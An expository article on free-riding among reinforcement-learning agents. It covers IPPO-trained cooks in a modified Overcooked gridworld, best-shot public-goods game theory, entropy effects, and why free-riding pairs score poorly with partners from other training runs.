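# Free-riding agents in Overcooked and Tag, and how they perform with new partners

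## Shared tasks, trained agents and tests with new partners

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs learn by trial and error in the same environment, often to complete a task together. A pair trained this way can reach a good joint score while one of the two barely works, because its partner does the job and both collect the reward. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, report this outcome in two simple simulated games, a kitchen and a chase. They link it to the poor results they often saw when they split up the pairs and matched members from different training runs. If both programs in a new pair have learned to leave the work to a partner, little of it gets done.

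A free-rider collects the shared reward while contributing much less effort than its partner. The partner, called the worker, does the task.

### Agents, policies and payoffs

An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability based on what the agent observes, such as a 70 per cent chance of going left and a 30 per cent chance of staying put. In most current work the policy is a neural network. After each step the environment returns a number called the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the total reward over time as large as possible. Nobody writes the behaviour by hand, so an agent can learn to stand still if doing so earns reward.

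In a multi-agent problem, each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) classify these problems by how the agents' rewards are related in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. In a cooperative problem, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive problem, their rewards sum to zero. In a mixed-motive problem, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict.

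The games that matter here look cooperative, but strictly they are mixed-motive, because effort has a price. Qu and colleagues write the payoff of agent *i* as

$$u_i = R(a_1,\dots,a_N) - c_i(a_i)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_N$ are the actions of the $N$ agents. Every agent receives the same shared reward $R$, which depends on all of their actions. The private cost $c_i$ depends only on agent *i*'s action and applies only to agent *i*.

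In an invented example, two robots must clear a table. A clear table is worth 10 to each robot, and clearing it takes 3 in effort. If one robot does all the work, its payoff is 7 and the idle robot's is 10. If they split the work evenly, each gets 8.5. The payoffs add up to 17 either way, so one cannot tell from the joint score who did the work.

Economists call games of this form public goods games. Everyone benefits from the good, including players who did not help provide it. One example is Clean Up, from the suite of test games in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). Players earn reward by harvesting berries, which grow poorly when a nearby river gets too dirty. Cleaning the river helps all the players, but each does better in the short run by harvesting while someone else cleans.

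### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A learning agent's strategy is its policy. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, because neither would gain by switching sides alone.

A game can have many equilibria, and an equilibrium can be unfair or worse for everyone than another. Two pairs of agents that learn the same game from different random starting points may therefore settle on different ways of playing, each of which works as long as the pair stays together.

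Training may not reach an equilibrium. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that agents learning together arrive at a Nash equilibrium if the learning converges. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, point out that Nash equilibria may be intractable to compute. A flat training curve is therefore evidence of an equilibrium, but not proof. A direct check would be to freeze one agent and train the other from scratch against it. If the retrained agent gets a higher reward than before, the pair was not in equilibrium.

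### IPPO, the usual baseline

The agents that free-ride in the experiments are trained with independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO). IPPO runs one copy of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for a single learner, for each agent.

Each agent has a policy and also a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come from the current position. The agents play some episodes. For every action it took, an agent then compares what followed with what its critic had predicted, and the difference is the action's advantage, $A$. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and the rest less so. PPO also restrains each update. If $\rho$ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, the agent maximises the average of

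$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\kappa,\,1+\kappa)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits and $\kappa$ is typically 0.2. Once an action has become 20 per cent more likely than before, making it likelier still earns nothing in that round. Then the agents play again with their new policies and the cycle repeats.

"Independent" means that each agent treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem, which undermines the usual guarantees that learning will converge.

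Even so, IPPO does well in practice. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) tested it on 16 combat scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a team of units fights a computer-controlled army. On one hard map, IPPO won 80 per cent of its games. They cite a win rate of zero for MAPPO, a related method whose critic sees the full state of the game.

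Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) closed that gap in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, where both methods reached 98 per cent or better on the same map. MAPPO did better on some other tasks, such as the five-player version of the card game Hanabi, where it averaged 23.0 points against IPPO's 20.8. IPPO is simple and usually performs nearly as well as MAPPO, which makes it a fair baseline for any new method. Qu and colleagues had a further reason to choose it, because their own method is IPPO with one addition, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that addition.

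In both studies, the scores come from teams whose members had trained together and shared a single reward. IPPO needs no change to handle private costs, since each copy of the algorithm can maximise its own agent's payoff. But nothing in the method then prevents an agent from doing less work whenever its partner will make up the difference.

### Training performance and cross-play

Training performance is the score agents get when evaluated with the partner they trained with. Cross-play performance is the score they get with partners from other training runs, without any further learning. The runs use the same algorithm and game and differ only in their random seed, the number that determines the networks' starting weights and the chance events of training.

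Researchers display training and cross-play scores in one matrix. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition for two-player games: the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average score when the first player comes from run *i* and the second from run *j*. The diagonal entries are training scores, and the other entries are cross-play scores.

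Here is an invented matrix for three runs of a two-player game. In runs A and C the first player became the worker, and in run B the second player did.

| | Second player from A | Second player from B | Second player from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First player from A** | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| **First player from B** | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| **First player from C** | 90 | 60 | 100 |

Judged by the diagonal, where players are paired with their original partners, all three runs succeeded. Off the diagonal, the first player from B scores nothing with the second player from A or C, because all three are free-riders. The first player from A and the second player from B are both workers, and they complete the task but run into each other, scoring 60. A worker from A with a free-rider from C does almost as well as the original pairs, because their roles happen to fit.

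Average performance is 100 in training and 50 in cross-play. The gap is the usual measure of how badly agents perform with new partners, but it doesn't show how much pairs vary. Of the six cross-play pairs in the table, two score 90 and two score 0. Runs A and B together score either 60 or 0 depending on which run supplies the first player, so Wolski and colleagues average over both seatings when they score a pair of runs. In a larger matrix, the low scores of free-riders paired with each other form a checkerboard, which Qu and colleagues treat as the sign of free-riding.

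A large matrix can also look like more evidence than it is. Thirty runs fill 870 off-diagonal cells, but each run appears in 58 of them, so a few unusual runs can skew the overall results. Wolski and colleagues make this point about a batch in which three of eight runs were noticeably weak.

Wolski and colleagues tested whether an agent from another run of the same code is really a stranger. They trained agents for the cooperative card game Yokai with 22 variants of one program, dropped the 11 variants that played poorly, and compared cross-play within a variant to cross-play between variants. The averages, 4.89 and 4.85, were not meaningfully different, which is reassuring for tests that use partners from the same code. However, all their agents used Other-Play, an add-on to IPPO that Hu and colleagues designed to discourage arbitrary habits, and plain IPPO agents might be more sensitive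 to differences between variants. A human, or a partner built on different principles, could also be stranger than any agent in the cross-play matrix, so a good cross-play score is best read as a minimum requirement.

### Why unseen partners matter

Outside the laboratory, agents often cannot choose whom they work with. Hu and colleagues give the example of autonomous cars from different firms, which meet in traffic every day. Leibo and colleagues note that a carmaker does not know in advance whether its cars will make up a small minority or most of the traffic. Qu and colleagues mention robots that share a warehouse with people, and language models that write code together.

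Training with a fixed partner has worked extremely well for games such as chess and Go, but it fails here because a partner's unexpected moves hurt the agent, whereas an opponent's tend to help it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains this with two small decision trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for a perfect opponent and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the collaborative one, the agent plans for a perfect partner and expects 8 points, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1.

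A fixed division of labour is especially vulnerable to this. Leibo and colleagues designed their tests to penalise it by drawing agents independently from the trained population, so no training method can settle beforehand who will do what. Their trained agents had weaknesses that training scores had not shown. They also found that agents trained to maximise the group's total reward were often less robust with unfamiliar partners than agents trained on their individual reward, so giving everyone the same goal does not by itself ensure robustness.

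### The kitchen and the chase

Both of the games in which Qu and colleagues found free-riding are adaptations of established test problems.

Carroll and colleagues turned Overcooked, a video game about cooks in a hectic kitchen, into a simplified two-player benchmark. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it, which gives them both 20 points. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well together but far worse with a model of human play.

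Tag comes from Lowe and colleagues, who called it predator-prey. Slower chasers work together to catch a faster runner among large obstacles. Each time they touch the runner, the chasers gain reward and the runner loses reward.

The original Overcooked has no penalty for moving, so a cook saves nothing by standing idle. Qu and colleagues added a movement penalty to their version, which gives each cook a reason to leave the moving to its partner.

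## Why letting a partner do the work can be an equilibrium

When one cook can fill the pot alone, a second cook who helps spends effort without increasing the reward. Qu and colleagues reduce this situation to a one-round game in which two players each either contribute or idle. If at least one contributes, the task succeeds and both receive a shared reward of 1. If both idle, both get nothing. Each player who contributes loses 0.4 from their own payoff. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

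| | Second player contributes | Second player idles |
|---|---|---|
| **First player contributes** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 1.0 |
| **First player idles** | 1.0, 0.6 | 0, 0 |

Economists call this a best-shot public good, because the group benefits only from its largest single contribution. For example, once one person has called the fire brigade, a second call adds nothing. A weakest-link good is the opposite extreme, where the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone, as when several people each maintain one link of a chain. Idling is unattractive in that case because the idle player ruins its own reward too.

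Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected people to free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Their experiments, in which players took turns moving, strongly confirmed this. The amount of free-riding to expect therefore depends heavily on the task, and is highest when one agent can finish the task alone, as with a best-shot good.

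### Three equilibria

Contributing yields 0.6 whatever the partner does, while idling yields 1.0 if the partner contributes and 0 if the partner idles. An agent therefore does best by idling when its partner contributes and contributing when its partner idles.

That gives two equilibria, each with one worker and one free-rider. The worker gets 0.6 and the free-rider gets 1.0. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the worker would drop to 0 if it stopped working and the free-rider would drop to 0.6 if it started.

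*Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2006) studies the same payoffs, with any cost between 0 and 1, among players who benefit from their neighbours' work. In a star-shaped network, where one central player is linked to all the others, there are two equilibria. Either the centre works and everyone else free-rides, or everyone else works and the centre free-rides. The second is an equilibrium even though all the outer players bear the cost for a result the centre could produce alone.

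The two-player game has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose the partner contributes with probability $q$. Contributing always yields 0.6, while idling yields 1 if the partner contributes and 0 otherwise, which averages $q$. The two options are equally good when $q = 0.6$, so if both players contribute 60 per cent of the time, neither can gain by changing strategy. Each then gets 0.6 on average, the same as it would get by always contributing, and the task fails in 16 per cent of rounds ($0.4 \times 0.4$) because both idle.

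*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced the version with any number of players. Diekmann pointed out that the randomising equilibrium gives players a very low expected payoff, and connected the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each bystander to leave an emergency to the others. In this equilibrium, larger groups fail more often. With a cost of 0.4 and three players, each contributes about 37 per cent of the time and the task fails in 25 per cent of rounds. With ten players, each contributes about 10 per cent of the time and the task fails in 36 per cent of rounds.

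The one-worker equilibria avoid this, since one designated worker is enough for a group of any size. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace let players revise their choices over time with occasional errors, so the volunteer can change. But in the long run, the volunteer need not be the player with the lowest cost of volunteering.

### The degree of free-riding

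Qu and colleagues measure how unequal an equilibrium is by comparing what the two players expect to pay for their own effort:

$$\delta = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[c(a_1)] - \mathbb{E}[c(a_2)]\,\big|$$

Here $c$ is the private cost, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the players' randomisation, and δ is the degree of free-riding. If the players contribute with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, their expected costs are $0.4p_1$ and $0.4p_2$, so δ is $0.4\,|p_1 - p_2|$. It is 0.4, the most this game allows, at the equilibria where only one player works, and 0 at the equilibrium where both randomise.

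The measure δ is in the same units as the cost, so a value of 0.4 is extreme in this game but would be trivial in one where the work costs 50. It does not reflect how much work gets done, so two players who both always idle have a δ of 0. It also assumes that both players face the same costs. If one had the harder job, a gap in cost could appear even when both tried equally hard.

δ describes an equilibrium, where the free-rider has nothing to gain by working. That separates it from a lazy agent, which idles because learning failed to show it that its actions matter.

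### Why learning leaves the equal split

Two identical learners might be expected to end up at the equal, randomising equilibrium. The first player's expected payoff shows why they don't:

$$U_1 = p_2 + p_1\,(0.6 - p_2)$$

The player controls only $p_1$. Raising it increases the player's expected reward when the partner contributes less than 60 per cent of the time, and lowering it does so when the partner contributes more.

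Suppose both players are at 0.6 and chance moves the first to 0.61. The second player now does better by contributing a little less. Once it drops below 0.6, the first player does better by contributing more, which gives the second a reason to drop further. The drift ends with one player always working and the other always idle. If both learn at the same speed, whichever was slightly more active at first becomes the worker. Separate training runs can therefore easily end up with opposite roles.

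In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) analyse a large family of learning rules in which a player tracks how well each action would have done so far and shifts towards the better ones. They prove that these rules reliably return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance only if it is strict, meaning that every player would lose by switching to anything else. The one-worker equilibria are strict, but the randomising one is not, because each player is indifferent between its two actions there.

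Their proof assumes that players know the average reward every action would have earned, but a trained agent lacks this information. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extends the negative result to players who learn from noisy and partial feedback, which is closer to how an agent learns from its own episodes.

A weaker test requires only that players who start near an equilibrium stay near it, and some randomising equilibria pass it. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) uses a condition of this kind, called uniform stability. It shows that an equilibrium that satisfies this condition throughout its neighbourhood must be collectively rational, in the sense that no joint change of strategy can improve both players' payoffs once the part of each payoff that its player cannot influence is removed.

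In the best-shot game, what is left is the same expression for both:

$$(p_1 - 0.6)\,(0.6 - p_2)$$

This is zero at the randomising equilibrium. It becomes positive as soon as one player contributes more than 60 per cent of the time and the other less, so splitting into a worker and a free-rider improves it for both. The equal split therefore also fails So and Ma's condition.

The two players end up with the same expression because of how the payoffs are built. In any game with a shared reward and private costs, a player that changes its own action changes its own payoff by exactly as much as it changes

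$$\Phi = R - c_1 - c_2$$

Game theorists call such a quantity a potential. When two agents each pursue their own payoff, they in effect increase $\Phi$ together. $\Phi$ is 0.6 when one player works, 0.2 when both work and 0 when neither does, so the agents end up with only one of them working.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, extend this idea to games with many steps. They prove that when such a game has a potential, agents that independently follow the gradient of their own payoff converge to a Nash equilibrium. PPO belongs to the same broad family of methods. But they also show that a game can have a potential at every step but none overall. In a kitchen, one cook's choices affect how far the other has to walk, so the other's effort doesn't depend only on its own choices. The two-action game explains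 why agents tend towards having one worker, but it doesn't prove that agents in Overcooked will end up there.

### Adding randomness

Reinforcement learning often pays agents a small bonus for randomising, so that they keep trying alternatives. The entropy weight, ε, sets the size of this bonus. Mazumdar and colleagues describe the resulting equilibrium, in which players favour better actions without always choosing the best one, as a quantal response equilibrium. In the best-shot game, the first player's best choice becomes

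$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.6 - p_2)/\varepsilon}}$$

and the second player's has the same form with the roles swapped. When ε is tiny, a small advantage is enough to make the player pick one action almost always. When ε is large, the player stays close to 50–50 whatever its partner does.

Qu and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so in the equal solution both players contribute with probability $p = 0.555$. This solution is unstable. If one player's probability rises by 0.01, the partner's best reply falls by $p(1-p)/\varepsilon$ times that amount. The factor is $0.555 \times 0.445 / 0.2$, or about 1.23, so the partner drops by 0.0123. The first player's best reply is then about 0.015 above 0.555, and the gap keeps growing.

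*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011) derives the same condition for a standard learning rule in which the probability of choosing an action depends on its estimated value. A difference in effort between the players grows if the factor is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If both players become more active together, the increase always fades because each then has a reason to cut back.

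With ε at 0.2, play settles where one player contributes with probability 0.883 and the other with probability 0.195, which makes δ about 0.28. The corresponding factor is 0.64, so small disturbances fade and the roles persist. Solving the two equations for other entropy weights gives the following stable outcomes.

| Entropy weight ε | Worker contributes | Free-rider contributes | δ | Task fails |
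|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 99.7% | 1.9% | 0.39 | 0.3% |
| 0.20 | 88% | 20% | 0.28 | 9% |
| 0.24 | 70% | 40% | 0.12 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 55% | 0 | 20% |

Free-riding disappears at an entropy weight of about 0.2475. When the reward is 1, it cannot persist above 0.25 for any cost, because $p(1-p)$ is never larger than 0.25. But this is a poor solution, because the players become equal by acting almost at random, and they fail the task in a fifth of all rounds.

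*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves a much more general result for fully cooperative problems with many steps. With enough entropy, an idealised form of gradient learning reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, so agents from different runs do as well together as agents from the same run. The paper also reports that making trained agents favour their most probable action more strongly can often recover the score lost to randomness.

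In the best-shot game, full greediness would work by luck. Both agents contribute slightly more than half the time, so both would switch to always contributing and earn 0.6 each. If the work reduced a contributor's payoff by 0.6 instead of 0.4, both would contribute slightly less than half the time. Full greediness would then make both of them idle, and the task would always fail.

### What a change of partner costs

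Without an entropy bonus, each training run ends with one full-time worker and one full-time free-rider. Their payoffs are 0.6 and 1.0, an average of 0.8 per player. If the first player becomes the worker in half of the runs and the second player in the other half, cross-play has four possible pairings, all equally likely when there are many runs.

| First player | Second player | Payoffs | Mean payoff | Result |
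|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Free-rider | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.8 | Task done |
| Free-rider | Worker | 1.0, 0.6 | 0.8 | Task done |
| Worker | Worker | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | Task done, cost paid twice |
| Free-rider | Free-rider | 0, 0 | 0 | Task fails |

Cross-play performance averages 0.55 over the four pairings, which is 0.25 below training performance. The task fails in a quarter of pairings, although it never failed in training. Pairs of free-riders account for 0.20 of the loss, and duplicated work accounts for the other 0.05.

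The drop depends on how evenly the roles are spread across runs. If the first player is the worker in a fraction $s$ of runs, the average loss is $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 if nine runs in ten have the same worker, and zero if all of them do. An environment that favours one player, perhaps by starting it nearer the onions, could therefore produce a free-rider in every run and still yield perfect cross-play scores. Detecting the free-riding would then require looking at the private costs.

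The size of the drop does not depend on how much effort the work takes. When the work takes more effort, duplicating it wastes more, but failing the task loses less because the pair saved that effort, and these two effects cancel exactly.

An equal split, which the agents moved away from during training, would have done slightly better with new partners. Two players who each contribute 60 per cent of the time earn 0.6 with their own partner and with anyone trained the same way. Pairs with fixed roles earn 0.8 in training but 0.55 in cross-play. Anyone who picks agents by their training score would therefore choose the fixed-role pairs, even though they do worse with new partners.

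The average payoff drops less in cross-play when the agents act with some randomness, because the free-rider then does some work and the worker sometimes rests. At an entropy weight of 0.2, the payoff falls from 0.69 in training to 0.57 in cross-play. The failure rate still rises from 9 to 21 per cent.

### When everybody does too little

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) uses "free-riding equilibrium" for a different problem, in which all members of a team contribute equally and all contribute too little. In its model, each member of a team of $n$ receives one $n$th of the team's output but bears the full cost of its own effort. A member of a team of six gets back only a sixth of the value it creates, so it puts in much less effort than would be best for the team. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a set of test environments for multi-agent learning, builds the same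 kind of equilibrium into some of its games. Since every member bears the same cost, δ is 0.

Qu and colleagues have an example that shows the difference well. Two robots push an object towards a target at distance $\bar{a}$, and their forces add up. The shared reward is $-\tfrac12(a_1 + a_2 - \bar{a})^2$, which falls as the object ends up further from the target, and each robot pays $\tfrac12 a_i^2$ for its own force. Without risk aversion or entropy, each robot's best reply is half of whatever distance its partner leaves uncovered:

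$$a_1 = \frac{\bar{a} - a_2}{2}$$

At equilibrium, each robot supplies a third of the distance, so together they cover two thirds. Both would be better off if each supplied 40 per cent. They supply less because each robot's objective includes the full penalty for its extra force and its own benefit, but not the equal benefit to its partner.

Yet neither robot becomes a free-rider. If one pushes a little harder, the other eases off by half as much. The first then responds with a change a quarter the size of its original one, and the difference dies out. In the best-shot game at an entropy weight of 0.2, by contrast, each reply near the equal split was 1.23 times as large as the change before it, so the difference grew. Each robot's penalty also rises steeply with the force it uses, so a robot that did all the work would incur a large penalty.

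Because the robots have only one equilibrium, agents that reach it in separate training runs will score the same in cross-play as in training. The scores will show no checkerboard pattern, even though every pair leaves the object short of the target. The same kind of shortfall occurs at the equal split of the best-shot game, where each player contributes 60 per cent of the time and earns 0.60. If both contributed 80 per cent of the time, each would earn 0.64, but either could then do better by idling.

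## Free-riding in the Overcooked gridworld

Qu and colleagues built a version of Overcooked in which cooks earn points by carrying onions to a pot and lose points for every step they take. They trained 30 pairs of cooks with IPPO. In every pair, one cook ended up carrying the onions while the other avoided moving and collected the same reward.

### The modified kitchen

The kitchen is a five-by-five grid with a pot in the centre and two fixed squares where onions grow. The two cooks start in the top left, in one of two symmetric arrangements. At every time step, each cook chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put.

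A cook picks up an onion by stepping onto it, which gives both cooks 1 point and leaves the square empty. A new onion appears there with probability 0.2 per step, so the wait is five steps on average. A cook can carry only one onion at a time. The pot is solid, and a cook delivers an onion by trying to walk into the pot from a neighbouring square, which gives both cooks another 10 points. An onion that reaches the pot is worth 11 points to each cook, whoever carried it.

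Each cook loses 0.2 points from its own score for every action except staying put. At each step, the environment carries out the two cooks' moves one after the other, in random order. If a cook tries to enter a square that the other occupies, the environment blocks the move and imposes a 2-point penalty. Both cooks observe each other's positions, who is carrying an onion and which onions are available, so a lack of information does not explain why a cook stands still.

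In standard Overcooked, both cooks receive the full reward for the soup and moving carries no penalty, so δ is zero however the pair divides the work. Agents trained in the standard game also fail with new partners, but for other reasons.

The modified kitchen also leaves out the soup recipe, so one cook can easily fetch and deliver onions alone. The penalty for effort is small. If the pot is on the middle square, a round trip takes only seven actions even from the farthest corner, and the cook loses 1.4 points and earns 11. In the best-shot game of the previous section, a contributor gave up 0.4 for a reward of 1, about three times as much relative to the reward.

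### Thirty runs of IPPO

Each run lasted about 2 million interactions with the environment, or about 15,600 episodes of 128 steps. The cooks' networks had two layers of 64 units, and the entropy weight was 0.1. Qu and colleagues also trained 30 pairs with SRPO, their risk-averse version of IPPO, and gave both methods the same number of interactions.

They then paired all 60 runs with each other in a 60-by-60 cross-play matrix and played 10 episodes of 128 steps for each cell. IPPO agents play each other in a quarter of the matrix, which has 30 training cells on its diagonal and 870 cross-play cells.

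All 30 runs produced free-riding, which is strong evidence that it is the usual outcome in this kitchen with these settings. If each run had a 10 per cent chance of avoiding free-riding, all 30 would show it only about 4 per cent of the time. But the runs all used the same layout, reward settings and network size, so they don't show how often IPPO produces free-riders elsewhere.

The IPPO agents' average score fell drastically with partners from other runs, and their scores varied much more. One would expect this variation if some of the new pairs work nearly as well as the original ones while others deliver nothing. SRPO agents did about as well with new partners as with their own.

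### Reading the checkerboard

Explaining the pattern cell by cell requires knowing which of a run's two policies fills which seat. Qu and colleagues do not specify this in their text, so the explanation below is a reconstruction. It assumes the usual arrangement, in which the first player comes from the row and the second from the column.

They do describe a diagonal cell as an agent "paired with itself", which could mean that one network plays both seats. But a policy that always idles would score nothing with a copy of itself, and the IPPO agents score much better on the diagonal than in cross-play. So either the diagonal cells contain the original pairs, or each network chooses its role based on where it starts. The first explanation is simpler and directly produces the checkerboard.

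Suppose also that the first player became the worker in 15 runs and the second player in the other 15. An even split is a natural assumption because the starting positions are symmetric and neither cook regularly moves first. The 870 cross-play cells then divide as follows.

| First player | Second player | Cells | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Free-rider | 210 | One cook delivers, as in training |
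| Free-rider | Worker | 210 | One cook delivers, as in training |
| Free-rider | Free-rider | 225 | Almost nothing reaches the pot |
| Worker | Worker | 225 | Both deliver, and they may collide |

When a worker is paired with another run's free-rider, its new partner stands still, just as its old one did, and the onions arrive at the usual rate. The score can drop a little if the new partner stands on a square that the worker usually crosses, because each attempt to pass wastes a step and lowers the score by 2 points.

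When two free-riders are paired, neither does the work. If both stay put for the whole episode, they receive no reward and no penalty, so the cell shows zero. Qu and colleagues point to these cells when they explain the checkerboard.

The result of pairing two workers is harder to predict. Unlike in the best-shot game, every delivery earns a reward, so two workers that stay out of each other's way could deliver far more than one. But each learned its route beside a partner that hardly moved, so both may head for the same onion, and neither has had much practice avoiding a moving partner.

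Pairs of free-riders make up at most 225 of the 870 cross-play cells, or 26 per cent, when the roles are evenly split. If those pairs scored zero and every other pair scored as well as in training, the average would fall by 26 per cent. A larger fall would mean that pairs of workers did worse than the original pairs, or that workers scored less with new free-riders than with their original partners. Qu and colleagues call the decrease drastic, which suggests that at least one of these happened.

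Sorting the runs by which player became the worker makes the pattern easiest to see. The block then divides into four squares, with the matched pairs in two opposite corners and the mismatched pairs in the other two. When the runs are in the order they finished, the same cells form irregular stripes and checks.

### What an idle cook would gain by helping

Qu and colleagues write that IPPO "converges to a free-riding equilibrium". This is an equilibrium only if the idle cook would gain nothing by starting to work while its partner carries on as before. They do not report testing this, but the kitchen's rules allow a rough estimate.

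Suppose the idle cook starts making deliveries, and let $n$ be the number it makes in an episode. The pair's total rises by $m$, which is smaller than $n$ if the helper takes onions that the worker would have delivered. If a round trip takes $L$ actions and the helper pays for $k$ collisions, its payoff changes by

$$11m - 0.2\,L\,n - 2k$$

The written rules do not specify the onions' locations, so here are two reconstructed layouts, both with the pot on the middle square. In the far layout, the onions are in two corners on the same side of the grid, and a round trip takes seven actions. In the near layout, they are two squares from the pot, and a round trip takes three actions.

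The supply of onions limits how much a second cook can add. After a round trip of $L$ steps, a cook that uses only one source finds it still empty with probability $0.8^L$, and then waits another five steps on average. Each delivery therefore takes an average of $L + 5 \times 0.8^L$ steps, which is 8.0 in the far layout and 5.6 in the near one. A lone worker can switch between the two sources and waits less, so it needs about 7.0 and 3.5 steps per delivery. The estimates below are for an episode of 128 steps.

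| | Far onions | Near onions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries by one worker using both sources | 18 | 37 |
| Deliveries by two workers with one source each | 32 | 46 |
| Extra shared reward for each cook | 150 | 102 |
| Helper's cost of moving | 22 | 14 |
| Helper's gain before collisions | about 130 | about 90 |

In both layouts, helping earns much more reward than the helper loses by moving. In the near layout, the onions run short and the second cook adds only nine deliveries, but their reward is still about seven times the helper's movement penalty.

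Collisions would have to be very frequent to cancel the gain. Suppose each one takes 2 points from the helper and makes both cooks lose a step of work. The helper would then break even at about 27 collisions per episode in the far layout, or one every five steps, and at about 15 in the near layout. A cook that can always see its partner, on a grid with 24 free squares and a pot it can reach from four sides, should be able to collide less often than that.

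Discounting makes little difference. IPPO discounts rewards by 1 per cent per step, so a delivery seven steps away keeps 93 per cent of its value.

The estimate's weakest assumption is that two workers would share the kitchen sensibly. A frozen worker will not give up one of its sources to a helper, and it may walk into the helper's path. Performance drops sharply in cross-play, which suggests that workers from different runs get in each other's way. But those workers learned beside idle partners, and a cook trained with one particular worker could learn to avoid its route.

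The scores of the SRPO pairs also support the estimate. Both cooks contribute in those pairs, and they earn more than the IPPO pairs do in the same kitchen, so more reward was evidently available than one worker could collect. This doesn't prove that an idle cook could have collected the extra reward alone, since both cooks in an SRPO pair have adapted to sharing the work.

### Why the idle cook might not find this out

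None of the 30 learners learned to help, which is odd if helping is worth around 100 points. This may be because a little help is worth nothing, so a learner that improves by small steps gains no points from its first steps toward helping a lot.

A cook that has almost stopped moving and takes a random step one time in ten makes about 13 moves per episode. In the far layout, a round trip takes seven moves in the right directions, so the cook will rarely complete one by chance. Most of its random steps achieve nothing, lose it 0.2 points each and occasionally end in a collision, so it is likely to learn to move even less.

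The 1 point for picking up an onion was presumably meant to help the cooks learn, but it does little for this cook. Three moves to reach an onion lose 0.6 points, leaving a net gain of 0.4. The cook can't pick up another onion until it has delivered the first, so if it never delivers, it gets that gain only once. It may also have taken an onion that the worker was about to collect, in which case the pair gains nothing from the pick-up and delivers later.

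Shared rewards make it harder for an idle cook to learn the effect of its own moves. The cook receives 11 points every few steps because of its partner, whatever it does itself. Its critic has to separate the effect of the cook's rare moves from this stream of rewards, which varies with how quickly the onions grow back. The penalty for moving, however, comes immediately after every move.

The worker did learn the same trip, but probably early in training, when both policies were close to random and both cooks moved most of the time. A cook that picks each of the five actions equally often moves in four steps out of five and loses about 20 points per episode by doing so, which gives both cooks a reason to move less from the start. Once one cook begins to deliver regularly, it has a reason to keep moving that the other lacks. The other moves less and less to avoid losing points, until it moves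 too rarely to learn anything new.

This account is a conjecture, but it fits the numbers better than a true best response does. It also differs from the account of the best-shot game, where the free-rider idled because a second contribution was worthless. In the kitchen, rewards add up, so a cook that gains 11 points from a trip and loses at most 1.4 by making it should work whatever its partner does, as long as there are onions to spare and room to move.

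The idle cooks are still free-riders, but if the estimate is right, they also resemble lazy agents, which idle because they never learned what their actions could achieve. The movement penalty would then matter mainly because it discourages exploration. Removing the penalty halfway through training would test this. A cook that idles to avoid the penalty would no longer have a reason to, while a cook that has stopped exploring might well continue to stand still.

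### Whether the agents are "Nash agents"

In the theoretical part of their paper, Qu and colleagues call the agents that learn to free-ride "Nash agents". For the Overcooked agents, "IPPO-trained" would be more accurate, because IPPO never calculates an equilibrium and the convergence proof by Leonardos and colleagues may not cover a kitchen in which one cook can block the other.

Because of the entropy bonus, any equilibrium the agents reached would be a quantal response equilibrium. It would probably differ little from a Nash equilibrium, since the entropy weight is 0.1 and each delivery is worth 11 points.

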